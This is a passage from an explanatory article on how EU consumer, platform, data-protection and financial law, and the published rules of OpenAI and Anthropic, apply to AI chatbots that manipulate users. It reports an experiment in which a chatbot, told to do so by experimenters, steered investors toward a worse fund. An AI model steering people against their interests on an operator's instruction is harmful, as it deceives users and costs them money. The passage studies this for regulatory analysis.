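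Greubel and colleagues point out that personalised investment advice isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 wouldn't automatically cover a chatbot like theirs.

### Other binding rules

Laws that don't mention fast or slow thinking may be easier to apply. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive protects consumers from misleading and aggressive selling. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains, a practice can count as distorting behaviour under the directive if it is likely to influence an average consumer's decision to buy. Authorities don't have to prove that it changed anyone's choice or caused significant harm. An "Are you sure?" prompt that appears only for cheap funds could therefore be illegal even when the sums are too small for the AI Act's ban to apply.

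Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. It names practices that guidance may address, including repeatedly asking people to make a choice they have already made. The ban doesn't apply to practices that consumer or data-protection law already covers. EU data-protection law requires companies to use personal data fairly, and European regulators have said that manipulative design breaches this requirement. EU media law separately bans subliminal advertising, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes.

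Data-protection law also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. This matters for FASCAI, whose table includes cases where the AI decides without consulting anyone. It may also matter for System 1 nudges. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A company whose staff nearly always accept an AI's recommendation may therefore struggle to argue that a person made the decision.

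Financial law places stricter duties on advisers. Greubel and colleagues explain that a chatbot recommending a particular fund based on someone's circumstances would generally be giving investment advice under the EU's MiFID II rules. The firm would have to act in the client's best interests and consider whether an equivalent product would suit them. US brokers can't satisfy Regulation Best Interest through disclosure alone. The regulator has stated that recommending the more expensive of two otherwise identical products isn't in a customer's best interest.

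Greubel and colleagues suggest an automatic check. If two products offer the same benefits and one always pays less, a firm shouldn't recommend the lower-paying one without recording a reason specific to the client. The check would catch the bad advice in their experiment without anyone having to decide whether the chatbot had manipulated the investor. It would be harder to use when products differ in several ways, as most do.

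Since August 2026, the AI Act has also required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. This rule wouldn't have protected investors in the experiment, because they knew they were talking to a chatbot but didn't know which fund it had instructions to promote.

### What developers' own rules cover

Some AI developers publish rules that limit how their models may influence users. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid a model from steering users to serve its own agenda, including through psychological manipulation or selective emphasis. They also forbid undermining people's relationships with others. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, rules out persuasion that exploits psychological weaknesses or biases. It treats reliance on the model as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. For example,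 someone who only wants working code may be happy to have Claude write it, but someone who wants to learn programming may not be.

A model that tried to persuade people through anchoring would seem to break Anthropic's rule. But an AI's developer often doesn't control when the AI's advice appears. A hospital or bank can use its own software to show a model's honest recommendation early, delay it or attach a question to it. The model may have no information about what the user sees.

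Instructions from the business using the model create another gap. Greubel and colleagues' chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, promoted the worse fund when told to. OpenAI's rule against agendas doesn't clearly cover this, because the agenda was the experimenters' rather than the model's. Anthropic's constitution addresses the problem more directly by letting businesses restrict what Claude does for users but not instruct it to manipulate users against their own interests. That rule would protect an investor only if the model identified the fund as the worse one and refused to promote it.
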